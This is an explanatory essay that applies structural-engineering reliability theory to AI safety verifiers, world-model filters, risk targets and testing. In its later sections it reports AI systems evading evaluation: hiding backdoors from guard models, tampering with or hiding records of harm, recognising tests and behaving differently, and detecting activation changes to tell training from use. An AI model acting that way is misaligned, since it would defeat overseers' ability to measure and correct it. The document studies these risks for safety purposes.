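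In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a similar failure with a simulated car. They added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car hit an obstacle. The networks had all been trained on data from the slower car, so they made the same wrong predictions.

### Learning from prediction errors

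Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot then observes. The size of recent errors sets a radius around the next prediction, and the filter acts on the most dangerous state within that radius, so its pessimism adjusts automatically. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors jumped, the radius grew and the filter steered away in time.

An adaptive version of conformal calibration controls the radius. A miss is a step where the error exceeds the radius, and the target miss rate in the experiments was 20%. After each miss, the method lowers its allowed miss rate by 0.04, which widens later radii. After each success, it raises the rate by 0.01. These adjustments cancel out at one miss for every four successes, which matches the target. This argument assumes nothing about how the data arise, so it also holds under distribution shift. With these settings, the observed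 miss rate differs from 20% by at most 17/T after T steps, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000.

That guarantee covers prediction errors only on average, and a single error at the wrong moment can be enough to cause harm. The method also caps the radius to avoid excessive pessimism, and choosing the cap again requires assuming exchangeability. The filter may violate that assumption, because its rescue manoeuvres can take the robot into situations absent from the calibration data.

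The results are still encouraging. Cao and Bansal tested several filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying successful and failed attempts for a total of 480 runs. When they fed the world model delayed camera images, their filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it treated too many states as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

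### Watching the assumptions

These filters are examples of a more general way to handle distribution shift, which is to check during use whether the model's assumptions still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent the conditions in which they apply, and want people to be able to monitor the relevant parts at run time. The specification can also require the system to stay within the conditions in which the model is known to be accurate. The verifier would then enforce the kind of limit that a code states as its scope.

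*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) develops this for AI agents built on language models. Before an agent acts, a separate layer checks whether the current situation lies inside the certified domain. In the paper's example, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms. The layer blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way, and it allows travel along a dim corridor only below a set speed. Outside the domain, all later guarantees lapse, and a human takes over or the robot falls back to a restricted plan. One open problem the paper lists is how to keep such guarantees valid as conditions drift.

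Monitoring an assumption can give a much earlier warning than counting failures. In the beam example, about ten independent measurements of the load would give a 90% chance of detecting the 20% rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An engineer who waited for beams to break would see about one failure in every 900 beams. For AI systems, a monitor could track how often agents receive unusual requests or how well the world model predicts ordinary results.

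But a monitor on the inputs can miss a new type of failure. A wind gauge at Tacoma Narrows would have shown an unremarkable 42 miles per hour. Comparing the deck's predicted and actual movement, as Cao and Bansal's filter does for a robot, would have been far more informative. Even then, someone has to work out what a discrepancy means for safety. Engineers in the 1930s could see their bridges moving but didn't know what the movement would lead to. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes the same point about self-driving cars, which must detect worsening visibility and also determine whether they can still drive safely.

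Monitoring also needs time between the first sign and the harm. The car had a few steps to react in the slippery zone, but a reactive filter widens its radius too late if the first large prediction error is the catastrophe itself.

### Whether revision can keep pace

Code committees can take years to revise a code because most loads change slowly. A load that rises by 20% over 50 years rises by about 2% in the six years between editions of ASCE 7, less than half the increase that the beam's surplus covers. If the load on an AI safeguard rose by 20% every six months, it would be almost nine times as high after six years. Research on the safeguards also moves quickly. Cao and Bansal published their slippery-zone result sixteen months after UNISafe appeared, while the climate task force has four years to propose its changes.

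AI developers do have one large advantage over the writers of building codes, because a new edition of a code doesn't change existing roofs, while a developer can update every copy of a verifier within days or withdraw the system altogether.

But faster revision leaves less time to collect evidence for each new setting. To recalibrate a filter after conditions change, a developer needs unsafe examples from the new conditions. Simulation can produce them quickly, but only if the simulator already reflects the change. Until the examples exist, the developer can follow the example of the Eurocode on wind and keep the system out of conditions the calibration doesn't cover.

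## What failure probability should be the target when the harm has no clear limit?

Every calibration needs a target, such as the Eurocodes' β of 3.8 or the 10⁻⁵ used earlier for a million AI actions. Code writers often take their targets from past practice, but they can also derive one by weighing the cost of safety against the cost of failure. Vrouwenvelder gives the elementary formula for the total cost of a structure:

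C_tot = C_b + P_f C_f

Here C_b is the cost of constructing the building and C_f is the cost if it fails. A stronger building costs more to construct but fails less often, so the total cost is lowest at an intermediate strength.

### The cheapest failure probability

Finding that lowest point requires a price for safety. In the first beam example, about 5% more strength cut the failure probability from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. That is a factor of about 2.7, or e, the base of natural logarithms. Suppose that every such e-fold cut costs the same amount, a, and that C_0 is the part of the building cost that has nothing to do with safety. Then

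C_tot = C_0 + a ln(1/P_f) + P_f C_f

The derivative with respect to P_f is −a/P_f + C_f, and setting it to zero gives

P_f = a / C_f

If dividing a building's failure probability by e (about 2.7) costs $5,000 and a collapse would cost $50 million, the best failure probability is one in 10,000 over the building's life. The expected loss is then $5,000. Dividing the probability by e again would cost another $5,000 but reduce the expected loss by only about $3,200. If a collapse cost a thousand times as much, the best failure probability would be a thousand times lower, and reaching it would require spending about $35,000 more on strength. As the cost of a collapse grows without limit, the best failure probability goes to zero, which no design can reach.

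Deaths complicate the calculation because including them means giving them a monetary value. Vrouwenvelder adds a sum for them to the damage costs, but notes that there may be ethical or legal reasons for a separate limit on the yearly risk to people. Liu, Yang and Frangopol (2021), in *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization*, avoid this by leaving deaths out of the costs. They find the reliability that minimises cost and the reliability that keeps the risk of death acceptable, then adopt the higher of the two.

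The Eurocodes follow this theory only loosely. They raise the 50-year β from 3.8 to 4.3 when failure would have serious consequences and lower it to 3.3 when the consequences would be minor, but they do not account for the cost of safety. They also do not specify whether economics or human safety determines the target. Vrouwenvelder concludes that code makers have not solved this problem.

### The JCSS table and its limits

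JCSS's *Target Reliability* takes the cost of safety into account. The committee based its one-year targets, which it calls tentative, on cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | β = 3.1 (10⁻³) | β = 3.3 (5 × 10⁻⁴) | β = 3.7 (10⁻⁴) |
| Normal | β = 3.7 (10⁻⁴) | β = 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | β = 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) |
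| Small | β = 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | β = 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) | β = 4.7 (10⁻⁶) |

The consequence class depends on ρ, which is the construction cost plus the direct cost of failure, all divided by the construction cost. Farm buildings and masts have a ρ below about 2, offices and flats between 2 and 5, and hospitals and main bridges between 5 and 10. The target failure probabilities roughly follow a/C_f, so they are lower where failure is expensive and higher where safety is expensive.

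The table stops at a ρ of about 10. If the ratio is higher and the sums involved are also large, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and warns that the conclusion might be not to build the structure. An AI system could easily exceed this limit. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to build and could kill a million people, and an analyst values each life at $10 million. The failure cost is then $10 trillion and ρ is about 10,000. Extending the table with the a/C_f rule would give a target of around 3 × 10⁻⁹ a year. That target would minimize the system's total cost, but the calculation leaves out the benefits, which at this scale might not exceed even the minimum cost.

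JCSS also excludes failures due to human error or ignorance, which it leaves to supervision and quality control. Vrouwenvelder sorts hazards into those that engineers foresee and deal with, those that are known in principle but overlooked or ignored, and those that nobody could foresee. The table covers only the first group. An AI target with the same exclusion would leave out a wrong safety specification and any danger missing from the world model. If these have a combined chance of one in 1,000 a year of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe, they carry an expected loss of $10 billion a year, however small the committee makes α.

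The advice on uncertainty is the hardest to apply to AI. JCSS recommends a lower reliability class when the load or the resistance has a coefficient of variation above 40%, as in many earthquake designs, because high reliability would cost too much. In the beam example, if the load's coefficient of variation rises from 0.20 to 0.50, cutting the failure probability by a factor of e from the same starting value takes almost twice as much added strength. That nearly doubles a, and therefore the best P_f.

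Applied to AI, this advice would let developers accept more risk because they understand their systems poorly, whereas a pessimistic world model is meant to make them more careful when they understand less. The economic reasoning is sound for a warehouse in an earthquake zone, because the owner can rebuild. But for an AI system with a ρ in the thousands, the advice on extreme consequences should take precedence. If making the system safe is too expensive, that may be a reason to do without it.

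JCSS also allows lower reliability targets for structures meant to last less than about ten years, since their owners have less time to benefit from spending on safety. An AI model that its developer replaces every year would qualify. But if each replacement carries the same danger, the public is exposed continuously, so the calculation should cover the whole period in which people run such systems.

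### Very large harm is not unbounded harm

The target is above zero for any finite C_f, however large. The table below assumes that each life is worth $10 million and that each e-fold cut in the probability of catastrophe costs $1 billion. The last column starts from a system that is certain to fail. The bottom row uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, which Häggström (2025) cites in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*.

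| Lives lost | Failure cost | Best P_f | Spending on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | $10¹³ | 10⁻⁴ | $9 billion |
| Everyone alive | $8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ | $18 billion |
| 10¹⁶ future people | $10²³ | 10⁻¹⁴ | $32 billion |

Counting future people makes the target about a million times stricter but adds only $14 billion to the cost. On these assumptions, the philosophical dispute over future generations matters less than whether each further e-fold cut in failure probability costs the same. Structural engineers can keep making such cuts by adding steel, at least against the loads they have modelled. Nobody has shown that AI developers can make even the first few at a constant cost, let alone all thirty-two.

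If C_f were infinite, every failure probability above zero would have an infinite expected cost, so the formula could no longer rank a careful design above a reckless one.

The expected harm can also be infinite when every possible outcome is finite. Suppose the chance of a harm of size x or more is 1/x, for any x above 1. Harms up to a million contribute about 14 to the expected harm, and harms up to a trillion contribute about 28. The total grows without limit as the analyst includes larger harms.

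### Weitzman, Nordhaus and fat tails

Economists have argued over whether climate change is a risk of this kind. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that limited knowledge naturally produces fat tails, where an outcome's probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome becomes more extreme.

For example, if an engineer knows the standard deviation of a normally distributed load, the chance that the load exceeds its mean by more than 3.8 standard deviations is 7 in 100,000. If the engineer has to estimate the standard deviation from nine measurements, the chance that the load exceeds its mean by more than 3.8 times the estimate is about 2 in 1,000, roughly thirty times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the threshold moves further above the mean.

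Weitzman combines such tails with the usual assumption that a dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. Experience can't rule out futures in which almost nothing is left, and in those futures an extra dollar is worth so much that its expected value is infinite. Cost-benefit analysis would then justify sacrificing almost anything for a little more protection. Economists call this result the dismal theorem. Weitzman's illustrative estimates, which he calls extremely crude, are about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and about a 1% chance of warming above 20°C.

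To get a finite answer, Weitzman caps the assumed loss from the end of civilisation, using a figure analogous to the value of a statistical life. The results then depend critically on that figure, which is presumably very large.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that fat tails are not enough to produce the theorem. Let c be a society's consumption. Near zero, suppose that the probability density of c behaves like cᵏ and that the loss of welfare grows like 1/c^(η−1), where a higher η means a stronger aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite if

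k + 2 − η > 0

It is finite with k = 1.5 and η = 2.5, and infinite with k = 1 and η = 3.5. It is infinite only if the tail is very fat or the aversion to risk is very strong.

Nordhaus also finds the assumption of unlimited loss unrealistic. Under the theorem's assumptions, society would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that had a 10⁻²⁰ chance of ending civilisation, and would still have to pay if the chance were 10^(−1,000,000). Societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when preventing them is very expensive, so Nordhaus suggests treating ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

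Nordhaus also offers a practical test. A planner works out how far buildings should stand from a fault line, first ignoring earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, then those rarer than one in 1,000, and so on. If the distance settles, the planner can use it. If it keeps growing, say from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best distance. An AI committee could apply the same test to C, the verifier's threshold for harm, by including ever larger and less likely catastrophes and checking whether the best value settles.

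Nordhaus concludes that Weitzman's dismal theorem, under which the expected loss can be infinite, probably doesn't apply to climate change. Evidence from past climates limits how strongly temperature can respond to carbon dioxide, and past economic disasters don't have a fat enough tail to trigger the theorem. AI has no comparable record, so this empirical reply doesn't carry over. Nordhaus's conceptual reply still applies, because the death of everyone alive is a finite loss unless someone decides to value it as infinite.

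Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the technicalities. One idea that survives Nordhaus's criticism is that once analysts limit the loss, the size of that limit largely determines the answer. Under the formula a/C_f, a committee that doubles its valuation of a catastrophe halves its target failure probability, and no measurement can show which valuation is right.

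### Numbers proposed for AI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could define these by estimated risk or by other factors, such as a model's capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which specify an ability that triggers extra precautions, from risk thresholds. Only a risk threshold could serve as a target reliability, because it limits the likelihood of harm as well as its severity.

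Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework defines "high" capability as one that would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 0% for expressing risk tolerance fully in numbers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many organisations instead judge the increase in risk over a baseline, but their baselines differ. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still described the published thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

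The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2%, because humanity faces many other dangers and AI might save it from them. Häggström warns against applying this figure to each new model separately, since at 2% per release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Even a one-in-a-million probability of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, though Häggström hesitates to treat that number as decisive when the probability is so small and the harm so large.

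Another number comes from the first nuclear test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly supported the test after estimating the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. The paper puts his estimate at less than three in 100,000, while The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) puts it at slightly less than one in three million. The original 1959 magazine article gives "three in one million", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

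In the 1959 account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated risk had exceeded three in a million, and it came out slightly lower. That limit was therefore a target in the structural sense, though it was based only on one man's judgement. The Compton constant for AI is instead an estimate of the risk itself. Max Tegmark, one of the paper's four authors, told The Guardian about calculations that gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, and called on companies to calculate the figure themselves.

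Engels and colleagues tested supervision in four games in which one language model tried to outwit another that was guarding against it. In one game, a model hid a back door in a program and the guard had to find it. From the results, they estimated how often a chain of guards could control a much stronger model, with a 400-point lead on a chess-style rating scale. The estimated success rate was 52% in debates and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. The games are far simpler than real supervision, so these results don't estimate the constant, but the failure rates they imply are far above three in a million.

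The paper also shows how repeated risks add up. If supervision fails with probability p each time and society relies on it once every τ months, the time until control is as likely lost as kept is

t = τ ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

At a constant monthly risk of 1%, the cumulative probability of failure reaches 50% in less than six years. At three in a million per month, this takes about 19,000 years. A target failure probability for AI therefore needs a stated period, as a structural target does.

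### Choosing a target and showing that a system meets it

Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to choose a threshold: study the risks people already accept, copy another industry's threshold, or weigh costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied another industry. The thresholds vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British regulators accept a probability of one in a million a year when the danger comes from transporting hazardous substances. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in 100 billion.

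If these limits were scaled to keep expected deaths constant, the yearly probability limit for an event that killed everyone would be about 10⁻¹³ on the British figure and 10⁻¹⁸ on the Swiss one. Aaronson's 2% is at least a hundred billion times higher. Measurement can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much risk people should bear for which benefits.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to choose the target. Häggström argues that AI companies need collective democratic consent rather than each person's consent, since individual vetoes would stop almost every large project. Structural safety targets have no firmer basis. According to the National Academies, nobody knows exactly what failure rate society would accept for buildings, and committees set low targets for high-consequence events "somewhat arbitrarily". An AI committee could also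 choose a target by judgement and consultation, but it would be much harder to show that a system meets it.

Compton's case shows how people can establish that a risk is very low without counting failures. Manhattan Project physicists calculated that burning air would always lose more energy to radiation than it gained from nuclear reactions, so the fire could not spread. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, later wrote that there had never been a three-in-a-million chance of ignition because it was impossible. The physicists' 1946 report was more guarded, calling further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. AI developers have no comparable calculation showing that a system could not escape control.

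They also have a reason to produce low estimates, since a strict threshold could block a profitable release. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and finally find the capability level at which the risk would become too high. Structural committees use reliability theory in much the same way, to tune a simpler check that engineers can carry out. But a committee can calculate the β of a beam that just passes its check, while the risk models for AI are still too unreliable to determine where the threshold should be, so Koessler and colleagues want them only to inform that decision.

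A target can still be useful before anyone can show that a system meets it, if the rules put the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström recommends. If the public limit is one in a million and the best argument supports only one in a hundred, the developer has to wait. Without that rule, the developer could use the same uncertainty as an excuse to go ahead.

### When every copy fails together

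Buildings mostly fail one at a time. Suppose 10,000 buildings each have a yearly failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and 10,000 power grids rely on one world model with the same yearly probability of a fatal mistake. Both groups average one failure a year, but about one building fails each year, while the grids all fail together once every 10,000 years on average.

The cost formula gives the shared model a much stricter target. Each building needs its own steel, but a correction to the world model protects all n grids for the price of one, and a mistake in it costs n times as much. The best failure probability is therefore

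P_f = a / (nC_f)

If a model serves 10,000 grids, its target failure probability is 10,000 times lower than if it served only one. Reaching that target takes just over nine more cuts by a factor of e. On expected cost alone, one very good model is better than several separate ones, because developers can spend their whole safety budget on it.

This reasoning assumes that losing 10,000 grids is 10,000 times as bad as losing one. After a single blackout, neighbouring regions can send power and repair crews. If every region loses power at once, none can help the others, and the damage could be far more than 10,000 times as great. Separate models would then be worth their extra cost, as long as they don't share a mistake.

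Engineers can also learn from separate failures that buildings are missing their target, whereas a shared fault gives no such warning. A mixture of separate and shared faults is even more misleading. Suppose 99% of each grid's failure probability comes from local faults and 1% from a mistake in the shared model. About one grid would fail alone each year, as expected from the target. That record would provide almost no evidence about the chance that all 10,000 fail together, even if that chance were a hundred times higher than the supposed one in a million per year.

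Releasing each new version to a few sites first gives developers some of the protection that buildings get from failing separately. A mistake that causes trouble within days will then damage 100 grids instead of 10,000, but one that appears only in a rare heatwave could go unnoticed until every grid has the new version.

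## Can a verifier's conservatism be checked against outcomes?

Once a committee has chosen a target for the grid verifier, it still has to find out whether the verifier meets it. If the world model is right, a correct proof guarantees that an approved switching plan will not overheat any line. A reviewer can confirm the proof by running it through a second checker. But the committee also needs the world model to be conservative, meaning that its bound on harm is at least as high as the real probability of harm. Rechecking the proof can't settle that, because it depends on the actual lines and weather.

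Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the world. Engineers outside software allow for whatever the description might get wrong by adding a design margin, which treats those errors as an extra load. A pessimism setting has the same purpose, so it matters whether anyone could learn from experience that the setting is large enough.

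### What a clean record can support

If the verifier rejects a switching plan and the operators use another one, nobody learns whether the rejected plan would have overheated a line. Structural engineers get some evidence of this kind from old buildings that would fail today's code but are still standing. When the possible harm is minor, an AI developer could let through a random 1% of the actions the verifier would block and count how many cause harm, but nobody could responsibly do that with actions that might cause a catastrophe.

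The missing outcomes also mean that whoever sets α will be pressed mostly to make the verifier less strict. Users see every day the work they lose to a strict verifier, but nobody sees a catastrophe that it prevents. Galambos could treat a lack of complaints about steel buildings as evidence of safety, but complaints about a verifier would come mostly from people who find it too strict.

Approved actions do have outcomes, but nearly all of them should be harmless. If each action causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n actions in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below p with 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%, which requires

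n ≈ 3/p

Supporting a claim that the rate of harm is below 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a single harm. The earlier calculation for a million actions gave a threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹² per action, which would take 600 billion harm-free trials to support. At one trial per second, they would take about 19,000 years.

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, already contain numbers of this kind. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes product code for a company called RobotCorp. The example allows a 1 in 40,000 probability of harm from scheming by the agent and another 1 in 40,000 for harm from mistakes. Supporting either figure with trials alone would take about 120,000 trials without harm, each covering the full exposure that the figure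 refers to.

Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar limit by a Bayesian route. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a clean run of any length, the odds of an equally long one are thus only even. The best-known requirement of the time, for civil aircraft, was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions an hour. An observer without prior beliefs could expect a median of 10⁹ hours before failure only after the program had run for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing, so testing couldn't show that a system met the requirement. The requirement was still reasonable, since in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

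Repairs make this check harder, because a repair can introduce a new fault. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A developer who retrains a verifier after each miss would face the same diminishing returns, and would also need a new clean record for each version.

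Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the procedure correctly marks each result as a pass or a failure. They also reject the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that other writers had attributed to them. How low a failure rate engineers can support depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it.

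Outcomes can at least show that a verifier's bounds on the probability of harm are too low. Suppose the bounds on a million approved actions average 10⁻⁸. If they are correct, the expected number of harms is at most 0.01, so even one harm would be strong evidence against them. But if the true average probability is 10⁻⁷, ten times the average bound, there is still about a 90% chance that no harm occurs.

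### Conservative Bayesian inference

A count of clean trials leaves out everything else people know about a system, such as how carefully its developers built it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more than most people can honestly give. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements, such as "I am 90% sure that this program has no faults". Its result is the least favourable answer from any prior that fits those statements. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution for tests with any number of failures.

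The simplest case shows how much a clean record can add. Let θ be the belief that the program has no faults, and suppose that it passes k trials. If it does have a fault, let u be the chance that the fault stays hidden for k trials. The probability that the program also passes the next k trials is

[θ + (1 − θ)u²] / [θ + (1 − θ)u]

Nobody knows u, so the method uses the value that makes the answer as low as possible. The result is

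2√θ / (1 + √θ)

For θ = 0.9, the guaranteed figure is 97.4% after the tests, up from 90% before them, when a faulty program might have been certain to fail. The least favourable fault after the tests has about a 49% chance of staying hidden for k trials. If k is 300,000, such a fault causes a failure about once in 420,000 trials. A fault that caused failures more often would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would be less likely to appear in the next 300,000 trials.

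The guarantee weakens when the claim covers a longer future.

| Future trials compared with past trials | Guaranteed chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| The same number | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 92.7% |
| 100 times as many | 90.5% |

The formula also limits how much testing can reduce doubt. When the initial doubt is small, passing k trials guarantees only that the doubt about the next k is at most about a quarter of the initial doubt, however large k is. A committee that wants to end with a doubt of 10⁻⁵ must start with one of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that to claim a median of a million hours before failure after a thousand hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe the claim at the outset.

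One source for that belief is the record of earlier products built by the same method. If all n earlier products succeeded and the observer started with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). It takes eight successes to reach 90%, and nobody has eight AI verifiers known to be free of faults. Another source would be the reliability of formal proof, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. AI developers could start keeping such a record now, because a disproved property is useful evidence even when it caused no harm.

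Salako and Muhammad warn that this kind of conservatism depends on the question being asked. The prior that gives the lowest answer to one question may not give the lowest answer to another, so an assessor has to repeat the analysis for each claim. The basic method also assumes independent trials. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. A verifier's trials would be far from independent. For example, a thousand switching plans approved during one mild week would provide little evidence of the verifier's reliability in a heatwave.

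### Proof loads and broken beams

Engineers rarely know how much more weight a standing building could carry, because testing it to its limit might make it collapse. But laboratories load sample beams until they break, and a bridge owner can test a new bridge with a proof load, heavier than normal traffic, before opening it. After a collapse, investigators can work out which member failed and which design assumption was wrong.

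The beam in the first worked example had a mean strength of 2.20, a mean load of 1 and a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose the builder applies a proof load of 1.8 to every beam before use and discards the roughly 3.5% that fail. If the test doesn't weaken the rest, their failure probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁷, more than thirty times lower. Ordinary loads would take far longer to break the same weak beams.

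The test works because a beam that holds a load of 1.8 will also hold 1.5. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such reasoning needs a continuous system and an identifiable source of stress, and that software normally lacks both. Programs fail on particular combinations of events that may not look extreme. Passing a hard test therefore doesn't guarantee that a verifier will pass easier ones. It might catch an elaborate act of sabotage but approve a simple plan that operates two switches in the wrong order. The physical parts of a world model are an exception. If the model predicts line temperatures correctly at 120% of normal current, engineers have good reason to trust it at 110%.

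Breaking a sample suits software better than beams in one respect, because copies of a verifier are identical, while beams from the same mill differ in strength. Whatever defeats one copy in a laboratory will defeat another under the same conditions. But Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and that engineers had no way to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another.

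Structural engineers can't check their whole calculation against outcomes either. They can check the half about strength by breaking beams, but they have to estimate the heaviest snowfall of the next fifty years from weather records and an assumed distribution. A stationary proof load on the Tacoma Narrows bridge would not have revealed how wind could damage it. For most ordinary buildings, though, the loads are familiar.

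### Tests with known answers

Developers could test a world model by training it on data up to a certain date, using it to compute bounds on the probability of harm from later actions, and comparing these bounds with what happened. They would have to keep later reports of the outcomes out of the training data, or the model would be reproducing known outcomes instead of predicting them. If the model gives each of 1,000 past switching operations a bound of 1%, there should be no more than about ten accidents. Twenty would be strong evidence that the bounds are too low, because if they held, the chance of twenty or more would be well under 1%. The result applies to similar operations by human staff, but it applies less well to an AI system's plans, because human operators avoided plans that looked dangerous to them and left no record of what those plans would have done.

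Blocked actions normally have no outcomes to check, so a tester can mix plans that are known to be dangerous, for instance from the physics of the grid, with ordinary plans and count how many of the dangerous ones the verifier approves. If it blocks all 300 of these planted hazards, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If 1 in 10,000 of the agent's own plans is dangerous, then at most about one plan in a million is both dangerous and approved. Supporting that rate with ordinary trials alone would take three million of them. The shorter test works only if the planted hazards are as hard to recognise as the real ones, and it fails if the agent searches for plans that the verifier misses.

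In a simulated world such as the exploding bandit, developers know the true probability of every harm, so they can test repeatedly whether approximations in the calculation push the verifier's bound below the true probability. If a verifier underestimates harm in a simple world whose rules it was given, there is little reason to trust it in a complicated one. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because the developers included the correct theory of the simulated world among the verifier's theories, and no simulation can show that those theories also include a correct one of the real world.

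These tests should cover the whole system, since accurate forecasts don't guarantee safe decisions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, traces how errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can lead to unsafe actions and persist when the model updates. A grid model might predict temperatures perfectly from the readings it receives and still approve a bad plan because a sensor has failed. A tester would have to plant both a faulty reading and a dangerous plan to find that weakness.

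### When the record or the test misleads

The trial counts above assume that people notice every harm. If a share h of harms goes unrecorded, supporting a true harm rate below p takes about 3/((1 − h)p) trials with no recorded harm. With 99% of harms hidden, supporting a rate below 10⁻⁵ takes about 30 million such trials instead of 300,000. If an agent can hide every harm, no number of trials can support the bound.

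Bengio and colleagues describe how an agent might exploit a record of harm that is accurate in all but a few hard-to-reach situations. The agent can try to reach those situations. Accurate entries fit both a theory about recorded harm and one about real harm, so even a million of them don't protect against later tampering. Records the agent can't access, such as a neighbouring grid's own measurements, would help more than additional entries in the same log.

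An agent that recognises tests causes a similar loss of evidence. If it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, only the other 10% provide useful evidence, so 300,000 useful trials require three million tests. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI systems detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour.

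Models can also detect changes to their own internal activations. LawZero's *Research*, a page of abstracts from the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, describes experiments in which researchers disturbed a language model's activations at one sentence, by blanking some of them or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it was. All the tested models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank activations during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use this signal to tell training from use. The experiments don't show that detecting the change makes a model behave worse.

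A learned verifier can pass tests for the wrong reason even if it doesn't recognise them as tests. If the planted hazards in its training data share a style, it may learn to block that style and let through a hazard written differently. It can also learn to understate harm if the people who train it reward answers they like, and they like hearing that their plans are safe. Testers with the same preference may not notice this bias.

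### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026 LawZero published a safety case for a predictor designed to avoid this last kind of bias. The predictor would estimate probabilities, including the probability of harm from another AI system's actions, and would have no goals of its own. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. A separate guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm too much compared with giving no answer.

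The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues group predictors with random initial settings by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Random settings seldom produce such coordination, and training does not directly favor it.

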